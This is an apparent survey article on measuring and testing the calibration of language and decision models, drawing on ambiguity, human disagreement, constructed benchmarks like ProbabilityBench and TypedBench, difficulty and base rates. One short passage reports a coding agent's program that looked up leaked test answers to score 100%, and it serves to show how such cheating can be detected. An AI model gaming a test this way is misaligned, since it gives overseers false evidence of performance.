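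The teams could also predict how each reviewer would label an item, and the three best systems overall built their label distributions from these predictions. This worked partly because every reviewer in the test also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict reviewers they hadn't seen in training. The leading systems on paraphrase and inference also used the reviewers' written explanations, so their scores may overstate how well a model can predict disagreement from the text alone.

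A study reported by MBZUAI found that a common score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence can be misleadingly high. The study recommends "soft micro F1", which gives partial credit for each label according to how many people chose it. This measure ranked training methods much as practising lawyers did when they compared the methods' outputs, but the check covered only one private collection of legal requests.

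Asking several different models doesn't reliably reproduce human disagreement either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models vote on 1,000 ChaosNLI items and compared their votes with the 100 human labels for each item. The average total variation distance between the two was 0.19 on the third of items with the least human disagreement and 0.35 on the third with the most. Some of this distance is unavoidable with only nine votes, since nine randomly chosen people would miss a 60/30/10 split by about 0.17 on average. The rest fits the paper's explanation that the models make similar errors and tend to choose the same label where people disagree.

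Models respond to ambiguity to some extent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 models disagreed with each other more on texts that people disagreed about, and that most were also more sensitive to small prompt changes on those texts. The researchers held out one person's label and compared the models' labels with it. Average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Another person would also agree with the held-out label less often on ambiguous texts, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models got worse.

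### Telling ambiguous items from a mixture of clear ones

Few projects can collect 100 labels per item, but even two independent labels per item can reveal whether a model is unsure because the items are ambiguous or because it can't tell clear cases apart. One label per item can't. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that looks at X-rays and gives many of them a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every one of these scans might be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly on each. Or half might clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, and the model can't tell which are which. In both cases the model is perfectly calibrated, and a tester with one label per scan sees half yes and half no.

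A second doctor's independent label separates the two cases:

| Scans the model gives 50% | Both say yes | They disagree | Both say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half clear yes, half clear no | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. If p is the share of reviewers who would say yes to an item, two random reviewers disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). Among items with the same confidence, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

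$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } p(1-p)}_{\text{item ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p}_{\text{model ignorance}}$$

where p̄ is the average of p. Item ambiguity is therefore half the rate at which two reviewers disagree. Suppose a model gives 400 complaints a 50% chance of being about billing, half of the labels say that they are, and two reviewers disagree on 80 of the complaints. The total is 0.25 and the ambiguity is 0.10, which leaves 0.15 for ignorance. About 60% of the uncertainty would disappear if the model could distinguish the complaints as well as the reviewers can.

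Ahdritz and colleagues extend this idea to what the model predicts. Instead of a single 50%, the model outputs a mixture, such as "all of these items are at 50%" or "half are at 100% and half at 0%". It has higher-order calibration if the items that receive a given mixture have that mixture of label distributions, whereas ordinary calibration checks only the average. They prove that two labels per item are enough for the split above, but recovering the whole mixture takes many more. The part of their error bound that comes from having few labels shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per item, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

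The method gives the average ambiguity of a group but can't show which of the 400 complaints are unclear. It also doesn't work for events that happen only once, such as whether a patient recovers, because nobody can observe a second outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues tested it on images rather than text.

For language judgements, the hardest condition to meet is that the labels are independent and free of mistakes. Two reviewers who each make random errors on 5% of clear yes/no items will disagree on 9.5% of them, and the formula will count this as ambiguity. If reviewers discuss an item before labelling it, they may agree on a text that supports either answer, and the formula will then understate the ambiguity.

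## Tests built so that the right answer or probability is known

A tester who wants an exact reference answer, rather than an estimate from reviewers' labels, can write both the cases and the rule that decides them. The tester can then calculate the right answer, or the right probability when part of a case is hidden.

### A peer-review world with exact probabilities

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, invented a conference that accepts about 24% of the papers it receives. A program produces each case in four steps:

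1. **Draw the facts.** The program draws the paper's type (theoretical, empirical or applied) and a level of 0, 1 or 2 for each of eight qualities, such as novelty and clarity. It also draws a random adjustment, R, which stands for differences between reviewing committees. R is 0 in 72% of cases and otherwise a whole number between −5 and 5.
2. **Apply a fixed rule.** The paper's score is a weighted sum of the eight levels, plus 0.6 for each of two favourable combinations. The conference accepts the paper if the score plus R is at least 11.5, unless the paper has a serious technical flaw.
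3. **Write a memo.** A template turns some of the facts into sentences. It always leaves out R and always adds eight irrelevant details, such as the month of submission. The model reads only this memo and has to estimate the probability of acceptance.
4. **Calculate the true probability.** The program takes every combination of hidden facts that would produce the same memo and finds the share, weighted by probability, that leads to acceptance.

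The fourth step uses this formula, where z is one complete set of facts:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{memo}) = \frac{\text{total probability of every } z \text{ that fits the memo and leads to acceptance}}{\text{total probability of every } z \text{ that fits the memo}}$$

In a toy version with two hidden states, 60% of papers have a sound argument and 40% have a flawed one. The evidence is strong in half the sound papers and a quarter of the flawed ones. The conference accepts a paper if its evidence is strong and its argument is sound, but the memo shows only whether the evidence is strong. Before anyone reads the memo, the probability that a paper has strong evidence and a sound argument is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the probability that it has strong evidence and a flawed argument is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. Only the first combination leads to acceptance, so when the memo shows strong evidence,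 the true probability of acceptance is 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%.

The real benchmark works in the same way with more states. One published memo describes a theoretical paper, and the published weights give this score:

| Quality | Description in the memo | Level | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Modest changes to existing techniques | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Significance | Narrow interest | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
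| Technical validity | Sound | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Evidence | Rated 3.8 out of 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Comparison with earlier work | Partly developed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Robustness | Holds under some changes in assumptions | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reproducibility | Partial | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clarity | Rated 3.9 out of 5 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The total is 12.0, so the conference accepts the paper unless R is negative. R is 0 with probability 72% and positive with probability 14%, which makes the true probability of acceptance 86%.

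If the memo left out novelty, the calculation would also have to cover its three possible levels, which have probabilities of 48%, 27% and 25%:

$$0.48 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.98 + 0.25 \times 0.995 \approx 0.93$$

The probability rises because a reader of the shorter memo no longer knows that the paper scored lowest on novelty. Leaving out technical validity as well would lower the probability to about 80%. Each of the three figures is correct for the memo it is based on.

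Dai and colleagues treat these three amounts of information as separate settings and calculate the Bayes error for each, which is the lowest error rate any predictor could achieve from the memos. It is 3.4% with all eight qualities visible, 9.1% with novelty hidden, and 10.9% with both novelty and technical validity hidden. In a second world, where the task is to predict whether a company will default on its debts, the Bayes error ranges from 2.6% to 16.7%. In the toy version, the Bayes error is 10%, because the best policy is to predict acceptance whenever the evidence is strong, and this is wrong for the 10% of papers that are flawed but have strong evidence.

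Turning facts into prose could easily make the calculated probability wrong. A writer who knew the outcome might describe accepted papers more warmly, or use a phrase too vague for a reader to recover the level it stands for. Dai and colleagues prove that the probability stays exact if the text depends only on the visible facts and a reader can recover every one of those facts from the text. Fixed templates meet both conditions.

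### Measuring the distance from the true probability

With the true probability p known for each memo, a tester can score a model's figure q directly, without grouping answers into bins. Dai and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the memos:

$$\mathrm{KL} = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The KL divergence is zero only if q equals p. For the toy memo with a true probability of 75%, a stated probability of 90% gives a KL divergence of 0.09, 50% gives 0.13 and 99% gives 0.60.

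KL is the part of the log loss that a model could still avoid. In the toy case, the model that states 90% has an expected log loss of 0.65. Stating the true probability would give a loss of 0.56, so only 0.09 is avoidable. With real data, a tester sees only the total and can't tell how much of it comes from the task.

Low KL is also a stricter requirement than calibration. A model that gave every paper a 24.1% chance of acceptance, the overall rate, would be perfectly calibrated, but its KL with novelty hidden would be about 0.36, based on the published figures.

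### How models did

Dai and colleagues compared 16 models, eight decision models and eight that write text. Each model received 25 example memos with their outcomes, because one memo can't show how this conference weighs evidence against novelty. The outcomes were given only as "accept" or "reject", not as the true probability. Each model had to give the probability of acceptance, even when rejection was more likely, so that this number wouldn't be confused with confidence in the chosen answer.

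OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest KL divergence in peer review, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in credit risk. Both models generate text and cost far more per question than the decision models. Perplexity's decision model was the cheapest, and more expensive models did not reliably give better probabilities.

A second experiment varied the number of examples given to two models. In peer review, Jev's KL fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50. The KL of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model that writes text, rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Luna was slightly better than Jev with no examples, but with 50 it was worse than the constant prediction of 24.1%. In credit risk, both models improved with more examples, and Jev improved more than Luna.

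The paper does not explain Luna's decline, and its results varied considerably between the three random samples of cases. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) similarly found that extra examples in a prompt generally raise accuracy, while calibration error changes erratically and sometimes increases. One possible reason is that a model infers too much from a few outcomes. Fifty papers, of which about 12 are accepted, contain many accidental patterns, and the eight irrelevant details in each memo add more.

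A KL above zero does not prove that a model is badly calibrated. Dai and colleagues invented the weights, so a model without examples can only guess them from what it knows about real conferences, which may not apply to this one. Even fifty examples leave most combinations of qualities unseen. Part of every model's KL therefore comes from not knowing the rule, and a model that doesn't know the rule could still state suitably cautious probabilities.

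Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, removes that source of error by including the information needed to work out the probability in the text. The test has 365 items based on 92 problems. Some state the odds, and others require counting or Bayes' rule. Jev's probabilities were off by an average of 8 percentage points in yes/no format and 24 points when the same items were choice questions with "True" and "False" as options. The larger error came mostly from giving "True" far too much probability whenever it was the likelier answer. Porcedda suggests that Jev leaves out a hidden "I don't know" when it has to choose. The formula for this fits fairly well, but Porcedda fitted it to the same 92 problems, so it still needs a test on new ones. The gap between formats matters when interpreting ProbabilityBench's results, because ProbabilityBench used the yes/no format,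 in which Jev was more accurate.

### Using known probabilities to test the measures

When the truth is known, a tester can also check whether a measure of calibration gives the right result. Dai and colleagues did this for multicalibration error, which measures miscalibration overall and within groups, such as empirical papers on narrow problems. It is the largest gap in any combination of group and confidence bin, weighted by how common that combination is.

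They fed the true probabilities into this measure as if a model had produced them. The correct result is zero, but the measured error was positive at every sample size they tried. Chance gaps cause this error, as they cause the noise floor of the ECE. The effect is probably stronger here, because the peer-review test has 54 groups and ten bins, and the measure is the largest of up to 540 gaps. A developer who tries to correct a positive multicalibration error on real data might therefore be correcting noise.

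Standard estimates of the Bayes error, which compare each case with its nearest neighbours in the data, also did badly. They were often too high, even with 4,000 cases, which would make a task seem harder than it is and a mediocre model seem close to the best possible performance.

The third check concerns the repeated-label method of Ahdritz and colleagues, which uses several labels per item to recover the mixture of clear and ambiguous cases within a group. With two labels per case in credit risk, the fitted distribution was only 0.017 away from the true distribution of two-label results, but 0.144 away from the distribution of true probabilities. These distances measure how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Two labels can take only three combined values, so a close fit to them is weak evidence that the method has recovered the finer distribution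 of true probabilities.

Knowing the exact probabilities also makes it possible to detect cheating. Dai and colleagues gave a coding agent the test answers and asked it to write a program that predicted them. In one credit-risk test, the program looked up the answers and got 100% right. When each prediction was scored by the true probability of the predicted outcome, the program's accuracy was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that the best predictor without the answers would reach. On real data, where the true probabilities are unknown, the 100% would have looked like the result of an excellent model.

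### Answers that follow from a written rule

TypedBench, which tests decision models such as Jev, uses questions whose right answers are known, rather than their probabilities. Sharma and colleagues wrote seven programs that generate texts such as support tickets, emails and server logs from templates. Each template is tagged with the relevant facts, and the program calculates the right answer from those tags using a rule stated in full in the question.

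A fixed rule sets each ticket's priority, so no reviewer has to judge how urgent it feels. The score starts at 0 if the customer only asks a question, 1 if the customer wants something done, and 2 if the customer is blocked or money is at stake. The rule adds 1 if the customer is angry and 1 if the customer is on the gold or enterprise tier, up to a maximum of 4. In one ticket, an enterprise customer who can still log in wants an email address changed and demands that someone escalate "NOW". The ticket gets 1 for the request, 1 for the anger and 1 for the enterprise tier, so its priority is 3.

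The rule fixes the label, so Sharma and colleagues could reword the question without changing the right answer. Jev's accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% across ordinary rewordings of the priority rule, with a median of 87.4%. Wordings designed to mislead lowered it further. A tester who used a single wording could therefore have reported almost any accuracy in that range, and the same confidence figures would have looked too low or too high depending on the wording.

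Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, found that even the names of the options can affect a model's answers. They generated tickets whose routing rule appears only in the options' definitions. One version of Laya, the open decision model, applied the rule correctly 74% of the time when the options were called "escalate" and "hold", and 89% when they were called "A" and "B". Removing the names from the model's input made all its answers independent of them. They didn't test Jev, so this may not be why Jev is sensitive to wording.

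Jev was underconfident on all six of TypedBench's main questions, which are about tickets and phishing emails. Its smooth calibration error was 0.4 points for the urgency of an email, 8 points for ticket priority and 12 points for whether an email was phishing. The priority and phishing results are stronger evidence of underconfidence, because Jev got every answer right on some of the other questions, where any confidence below 100% counts as underconfidence.

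Jev was instead overconfident on a question about harmful intent, which asks whether a message to a chatbot is harmless, a jailbreak (an attempt to talk the chatbot out of its rules), an injected instruction or a request for help with real harm. It was right on 96.3% of 300 messages, but its ECE was 2.8 times the noise floor. Jev made only about 11 errors, and it is likely to get messages built from the same template wrong together, so one or two templates could account for the result. Still, a single correction that raised all of Jev's confidence figures would make it more overconfident on this question.

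### Items with no single right answer

Sharma and colleagues also made some tickets unanswerable by deleting the line that gives the customer's tier. A ticket that scored 2 before the tier bonus could then be a 2 or a 3, and they counted both levels as fitting equally well. A calibrated model should give each about 50%. On average, Jev put 89% on one level, while the three sizes of Kev put between 28% and 51% on one level.

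The rule adds a point "if" the customer is gold or enterprise, so a careful reader could decide that a ticket with no tier gets no bonus, which would make Jev's 89% reasonable. Kev's figures aren't evidence of better judgement. A model that divided its probability between the two possible levels would put at least 50% on one of them, so a figure of 28% means that Kev also gave probability to levels the rule excludes. Even with the tier present, Kev's confidence about priority was low and its accuracy was 28% to 57%.

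*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) provides better evidence that decision models favour one of several equally good options. Munot gave three decision models lists of five copies of a correct option that differed only in position and a random name. Because the content was the same, each copy should get a probability of 20%. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities averaged 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, depending on the data set, and 37 to 79 points for Liquid's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

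Jev's gaps were larger, at 58 to 74 points, when the correct options differed from each other. One question asks which of two tennis players is older and gives ten passages as options. Two of the passages each give one player's date of birth. Both are needed to answer the question, but all three models put more than 90% on the same one. Such probabilities show which option a model would pick first, not how likely each option is to be correct.

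TypedBench also includes tickets whose correct department is missing from the list. When "none of the above" was available, Jev chose it 56% of the time, while the two larger versions of Kev chose it at least 93% of the time. Without that option, every answer was wrong, yet Jev's average confidence fell only from 99% to 89%. There were only 54 such tickets, but the drop is too small for a confidence threshold of, say, 80% to catch most of the wrong answers.

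### What constructed tests gain and lose

The main advantage of these tests is that each item has an exact target, free of the sampling error in reviewers' labels. A tester can also change one line of a text and know how the answer should change, as with the missing tier. The items can be new, whereas public data sets, such as the 37 on which *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested Jev, may have been in a model's training data.

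However, new items are not always very different from old ones. Sharma and colleagues' phishing program can produce only about 590 distinct texts, ignoring changes in numbers. When they generated 6,000 training emails from a different random seed, these included exact copies of 273 of the 500 test emails. After they removed the overlap, DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, learned to label every ticket and phishing item correctly. This shows that the labels are learnable, but DistilBERT never read the question, so it can only have learned to recognise features of the templates.

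Repeated templates also make the results less certain than the same number of independent items would, much as the 119 Colombian founding dates did in SimpleQA. On 3,000 fresh phishing emails, acting on Jev's probabilities led to greater losses than acting on its top answers. The difference was statistically clear when Sharma and colleagues treated the emails as independent, but not when they treated each template as one unit, because a single template caused the extra loss.

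A rule can also be incomplete. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 only the text and question for samples of the items. Its answers matched every label for five of the programs and 320 of 330 labels for the messages to a chatbot. All ten mismatches came from three templates whose rule didn't determine the answer. One was a role-play request about picking locks, which wasn't on the rule's list of harms.

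The wording of the options can also create a false finding. In Azizi and colleagues' first version, one option contained the routing rule and the other contained only "none of the above applies". Swapping the letters A and B between them changed accuracy, which looked like a preference for a position. When both options had full definitions, the effect disappeared for two of the three Laya models, which had been favouring the more specific definition.

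The most important loss is uncertainty about how people understand words. The headphones and parachute items depend on what people take "definitely" or "falling" to mean, which no rule written in advance settles, while the doubt in ProbabilityBench comes from facts that the memo leaves out. The model also skips the hardest part of a reviewer's work, because the memo already describes the argument as sound and the changes as modest. A good result shows that a model can weigh stated assessments, which is a much narrower skill than judging a paper.

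Dai and colleagues describe the fixed templates as a limitation and suggest having language models write richer memos, provided the two conditions for exact probabilities still hold. However, this could make the test easier. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) compared reading tests written by language models with ones written by people and found that the model-written items were often valid but easier for models to solve.

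Sharma and colleagues say that TypedBench "trades naturalness for exactness". They propose adding real texts with human labels and questions in the same format, so that a tester could compare a model's calibration on generated tickets and on tickets that customers wrote.

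## Why one model can be well calibrated on one task and badly on another

Jev, TypeSafe's decision model, was underconfident on TypedBench's generated tickets and phishing emails. In Islam's test on banking messages, however, its moderately confident answers were right less often than that confidence implied. Both results can be correct, because a calibration figure depends on how ambiguous the questions are, how hard they are, how common each answer is, who defined the labels and how the developer trained the model. These factors tend to change together from one task to the next, so comparing two tasks seldom shows which factor caused the difference in calibration.

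### Ambiguous questions

Most ways of measuring a model's uncertainty treat scattered answers as a sign that the model doesn't know. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that this is reasonable for questions with one right answer and unreliable for questions with several. They start from a standard identity, in which p* is the true distribution of answers to a question and p is the model's:

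$$\underbrace{-\sum_c p^*_c \ln p_c}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{item ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{model ignorance}}$$

If only one answer is right, the ambiguity term is zero and the ignorance term becomes −ln p(right answer). A model whose answers vary widely can't give a high probability to any of them, including the right one, so its ignorance term must be large. If its most common answer has a share of 40%, for example, the term is at least −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. A model that answers consistently may still give a high probability to a wrong answer, but a second theorem limits how often this can happen if the model's average log loss is low.

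Neither theorem applies once several answers are right. One of the questions in the study asks for the name of one princess in *Frozen*, and the reference distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. Consider two models:

| Model's answers | Entropy of the answers | Distance from the reference (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 67% Elsa, 33% Anna | 0.63 | 0 |
| 95% Elsa, 5% Anna | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The first model matches the reference exactly but has the higher entropy, so a tester who treats entropy as a measure of ignorance would rank the two models in the wrong order. A better formula wouldn't help, because Tomov and colleagues prove that for any set of model probabilities, one reference distribution makes them perfect and another makes them badly wrong. A tester can't tell which case applies from the probabilities alone. Comparing several models fails for a similar reason. If three models each put all their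 probability on a different answer, they disagree as much as possible, yet their average is exactly right when the three answers are equally likely.

To test this, they took two existing question sets, AmbigQA and *MAQA* (2024), and added a reference distribution to each question by counting how often each answer is stated in English Wikipedia. They compared these sets with TriviaQA, which has a single accepted answer per question. They tested three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after chat tuning. Each score below is the chance that, of two questions, a method gives higher uncertainty to the one on which the model's ignorance is greater, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

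| Method | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of repeated answers | 0.73 to 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| Linear probe of the model's internal state | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.57 to 0.65 |

The drop is large, but the three sets differ in more than ambiguity. The reference distributions are also questionable. Someone who asks for one princess would accept either Elsa or Anna. A model that always answers "Elsa" would normally be marked correct, but here it counts as ignorant because Wikipedia also mentions Anna. Tomov and colleagues got similar distributions from other collections of text, which shows that the counts are stable but not that a good model should match them. A better comparison is between questions within the ambiguous sets. The methods got steadily worse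 as the reference distribution became more spread out, and on the most ambiguous questions several of them ranked the model's ignorance backwards.

The kind of ambiguity matters too. Many MAQA questions, such as one asking for a component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel or oxygen), have several right answers however clearly they are worded. Most AmbigQA questions call for one answer, but it is unclear which reading the person meant. *MAQA* found that uncertainty methods lost much more accuracy on its multi-answer questions than on AmbigQA's. One possible reason is that a model that considers only one reading of an ambiguous question answers it much as it would a clear one.

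Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, studied right and wrong answers instead of distributions. They ran six uncertainty measures on five models and found that all six predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. On clear questions, answers with high semantic entropy were much more often wrong. On ambiguous questions, the error rate was about the same at high and low entropy. One of their example questions is what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. A model that alternates between "anagram" and "dyslexia" appears uncertain, but the answer key accepts both.

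They then gave an error predictor both the uncertainty score and a label marking each question as ambiguous or not. For some uncertainty measures, adding the label raised the prediction-rejection ratio by more than 10 points. This ratio compares the errors avoided by rejecting the most uncertain answers first with the errors a perfect ranking would avoid. The label helped even on TriviaQA. A language model labeled about 16% of TriviaQA's questions ambiguous, so the dataset only approximates the case of one right answer that Tomov and colleagues' theorems assume.

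All of this evidence is about ranking, but calibration suffers too. Suppose a tester uses agreement among repeated answers as confidence, and a model answers a question that has two right answers with "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33%. Its accuracy on such questions is 100%, so it looks underconfident by 33 points. On a clear question where the same model has learned a wrong date and gives it every time, the same method gives 100% confidence and 0% accuracy, so the model looks overconfident by 100 points.

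Ambiguous questions are hard to spot, so a tester can't easily correct for this. In Staliūnaitė and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, no single uncertainty score separated AmbigQA's ambiguous questions from its clear ones with an AUROC above 0.55. The model's internal states did better, at 0.71 to 0.73, but users of commercial models can't see them.

Another approach is to have a language model write several clarified versions of a question, answer each, and treat differences between the answers as a sign of ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) shows how gaps in the model's knowledge can distort the result. "When did the series The Office end?" could mean the British or the American series. A model that knows only one of the dates may give it for both, which hides the ambiguity. A model that answers two equivalent rewordings differently makes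 a question seem ambiguous when it isn't. The paper's method counts the distinct interpretations without answering them, which raised the average AUROC on three benchmarks from 0.609 to 0.633. It also takes much less compute, but it is still a weak detector of ambiguity.

### Popular misconceptions

A method can also fail on clear questions if many people believe the wrong answer. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) compares several methods on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. One part of the paper's own method measures ignorance by how much the probability of the model's answer would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. The other part measures ambiguity by averaging p(1 − p) over the answer's tokens, where p is each token's probability.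 The table shows how well each method ranked right answers above wrong ones, averaged over four models.

| Method | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Ignorance part of the new method | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Ambiguity part of the new method | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both parts combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

P(True) was the best method on TriviaQA, but the combined estimate was the best on TruthfulQA. The combined estimate hardly changed between the two, so the reversal comes almost entirely from P(True) doing worse on TruthfulQA. This is probably because P(True) asks the model to judge its own answer. A model that learned a myth from its training data will repeat the myth and then judge it to be true, but it may correctly judge a slip on a trivia question to be wrong.

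Grünefeld and colleagues say that TruthfulQA's questions, too, have ambiguous answers. That seems less convincing, because a widespread false belief doesn't make a question ambiguous the way the parachute item is. Results varied a lot between models, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.09 for most of the figures above, so the exact gaps are less reliable than the fall in P(True).

Semantic entropy got only 0.55 on TriviaQA here, far below the 0.73 to 0.91 in Tomov and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models and prompts, and they also tested entropy against different targets. Tomov and colleagues tested it against the model's ignorance, which they measured by the probability the model assigned to the right answer. They calculated both this probability and the entropy from the same distribution of answers, and they prove that the two must be related on clear questions.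 Here the target was whether the model's answer was right, which entropy predicted much less well. Entropy's collapse on ambiguous questions may therefore be steeper in their table than it would be if the goal were only to catch wrong answers.

### Difficulty

People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a preregistered study of 11 models on six question sets. Overall, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where their average score was 58.6%. On two easier sets, science questions and reading comprehension from the SAT, every model except the smallest was underconfident.

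Logic puzzles differ from science questions in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which they could vary difficulty alone. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model then guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers don't have to wait for results or group the answers. The models were overconfident about guesses within one year, with an average confidence of 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. They were underconfident about guesses within 20 years, with an average confidence of 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

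Averaged over the 11 models, stated confidence on LifeEval rose by 46 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, a little more than half of the 82-point rise in the true probability. As a result, the models were overconfident by 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by 12 on the easiest. If they had stated their average confidence of about 61% every time, the pattern would have been the same but the errors larger, with 51 points of overconfidence on the hardest questions and 31 of underconfidence on the easiest.

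Models differ greatly from one another, which the average doesn't show. Michael and colleagues fitted a line to each model's overconfidence as difficulty increased. They defined difficulty as 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct. A model that guesses well would have a slope of about 1 if its confidence never changed, and 0 if its confidence fell as much as difficulty rose.

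| Model | Average confidence | True probability | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.092 |

Nearly constant confidence accounts for essentially all of the effect in Claude Haiku 3, while DeepSeek-R1 shows hardly any effect. Rounding isn't the cause, because GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 both gave only multiples of 5%, but GPT-4o's slope was much lower.

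Constant confidence explains why the error changes with difficulty, but it doesn't explain why the models were overconfident on average. A model that always stated its overall accuracy would be overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones and perfectly calibrated on the whole test. The 9-point excess of confidence over accuracy across the six question sets needs another explanation, possibly tuning on ratings from people who prefer confident answers.

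The LifeEval result applies only partly to factual lookups, because LifeEval's prompts make it obvious which questions are hard. Nobody can predict a stranger's death to within a year, and the prompt states that margin. A question about an obscure founding date is hard only for someone who hasn't learned the date, and its wording makes the difficulty much less obvious. Models may well adjust their confidence less on such questions than on LifeEval.

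Some evidence of this comes from a graduate economics exam. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of each task. The models could identify the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success rate. Red herrings also hurt performance most on tasks the models had rated easy, so a user who checked only the answers to problems rated hard would have missed many of these mistakes.

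### Base rates

Calibration also depends on how common each label is in the data. Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that calibration is a property of a model and a dataset together. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive very different proportions of it. Jev gives the same probability for the same text and prompt whoever sends it, so it can't be calibrated for both companies.

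Suppose that 20% of one company's messages are spam, and that 80% of the messages with a certain kind of wording are spam. The odds of spam are 0.25 to 1 before anyone reads the message and 4 to 1 afterwards, so the wording multiplies the odds by 16. At the other company only 2% of messages are spam, which makes the starting odds 0.0204 to 1. The same wording raises them to

$$0.0204 \times 16 \approx 0.327, \qquad \text{a probability of } \frac{0.327}{1.327} \approx 0.25$$

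A model's estimate of 0.8 for the probability of spam is exactly right at the first company and 55 points too high at the second. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

| Correct where 20% is spam | Correct where 2% is spam |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 89% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% |

The bottom row shows that base rates matter little when the text makes it clear whether a message is spam. They matter a great deal for doubtful messages, where people most need a reliable probability. The calculation also assumes that spam looks similar at both companies, and that legitimate mail does too. If one company's customers write messages that read like advertisements, the factor of 16 would also be wrong.

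Molas's title is stronger than the argument, which shows that one fixed set of probabilities can't suit two companies with different base rates. It doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong for either company in particular. That would take a test on that company's messages. The user can also state the base rate in the prompt or include labelled examples, and in ProbabilityBench Jev's probabilities improved somewhat when it was given 50 examples. Molas also cites tweets in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of landing heads. If the tweets are accurate, this is a different fault, because the correct probability was in the prompt.

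### Crash reports and rare labels

The largest audit of Jev on real text illustrates the effect of base rates. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) had Jev read the accounts that Texas police officers write after road crashes and answer 16 yes/no questions about each, such as whether it mentions fatigue, a pregnant person or a driver going the wrong way. Three people with graduate training in transport safety then labelled a sample of 400 accounts without seeing Jev's answers. Their labels had to reflect what the account states, not what they thought had probably happened. This produced 2,416 usable judgments, which Rafe and Das weighted to represent 150,000 randomly chosen accounts.

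The calibration slope was 1.63, so Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough and the usual verdict would be that it was underconfident. But the intercept was −0.82, far enough from zero to matter. Together the two numbers imply these rates:

| Jev's probability of "yes" | Share that are "yes", according to the fitted line |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 46% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 95% | 98% |

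Jev was underconfident when it was nearly sure of either answer, but overconfident when it gave "yes" a probability between 50% and about 79%. Few answers fell in that range. For every question, less than 3% of the accounts got a probability between 30% and 70%.

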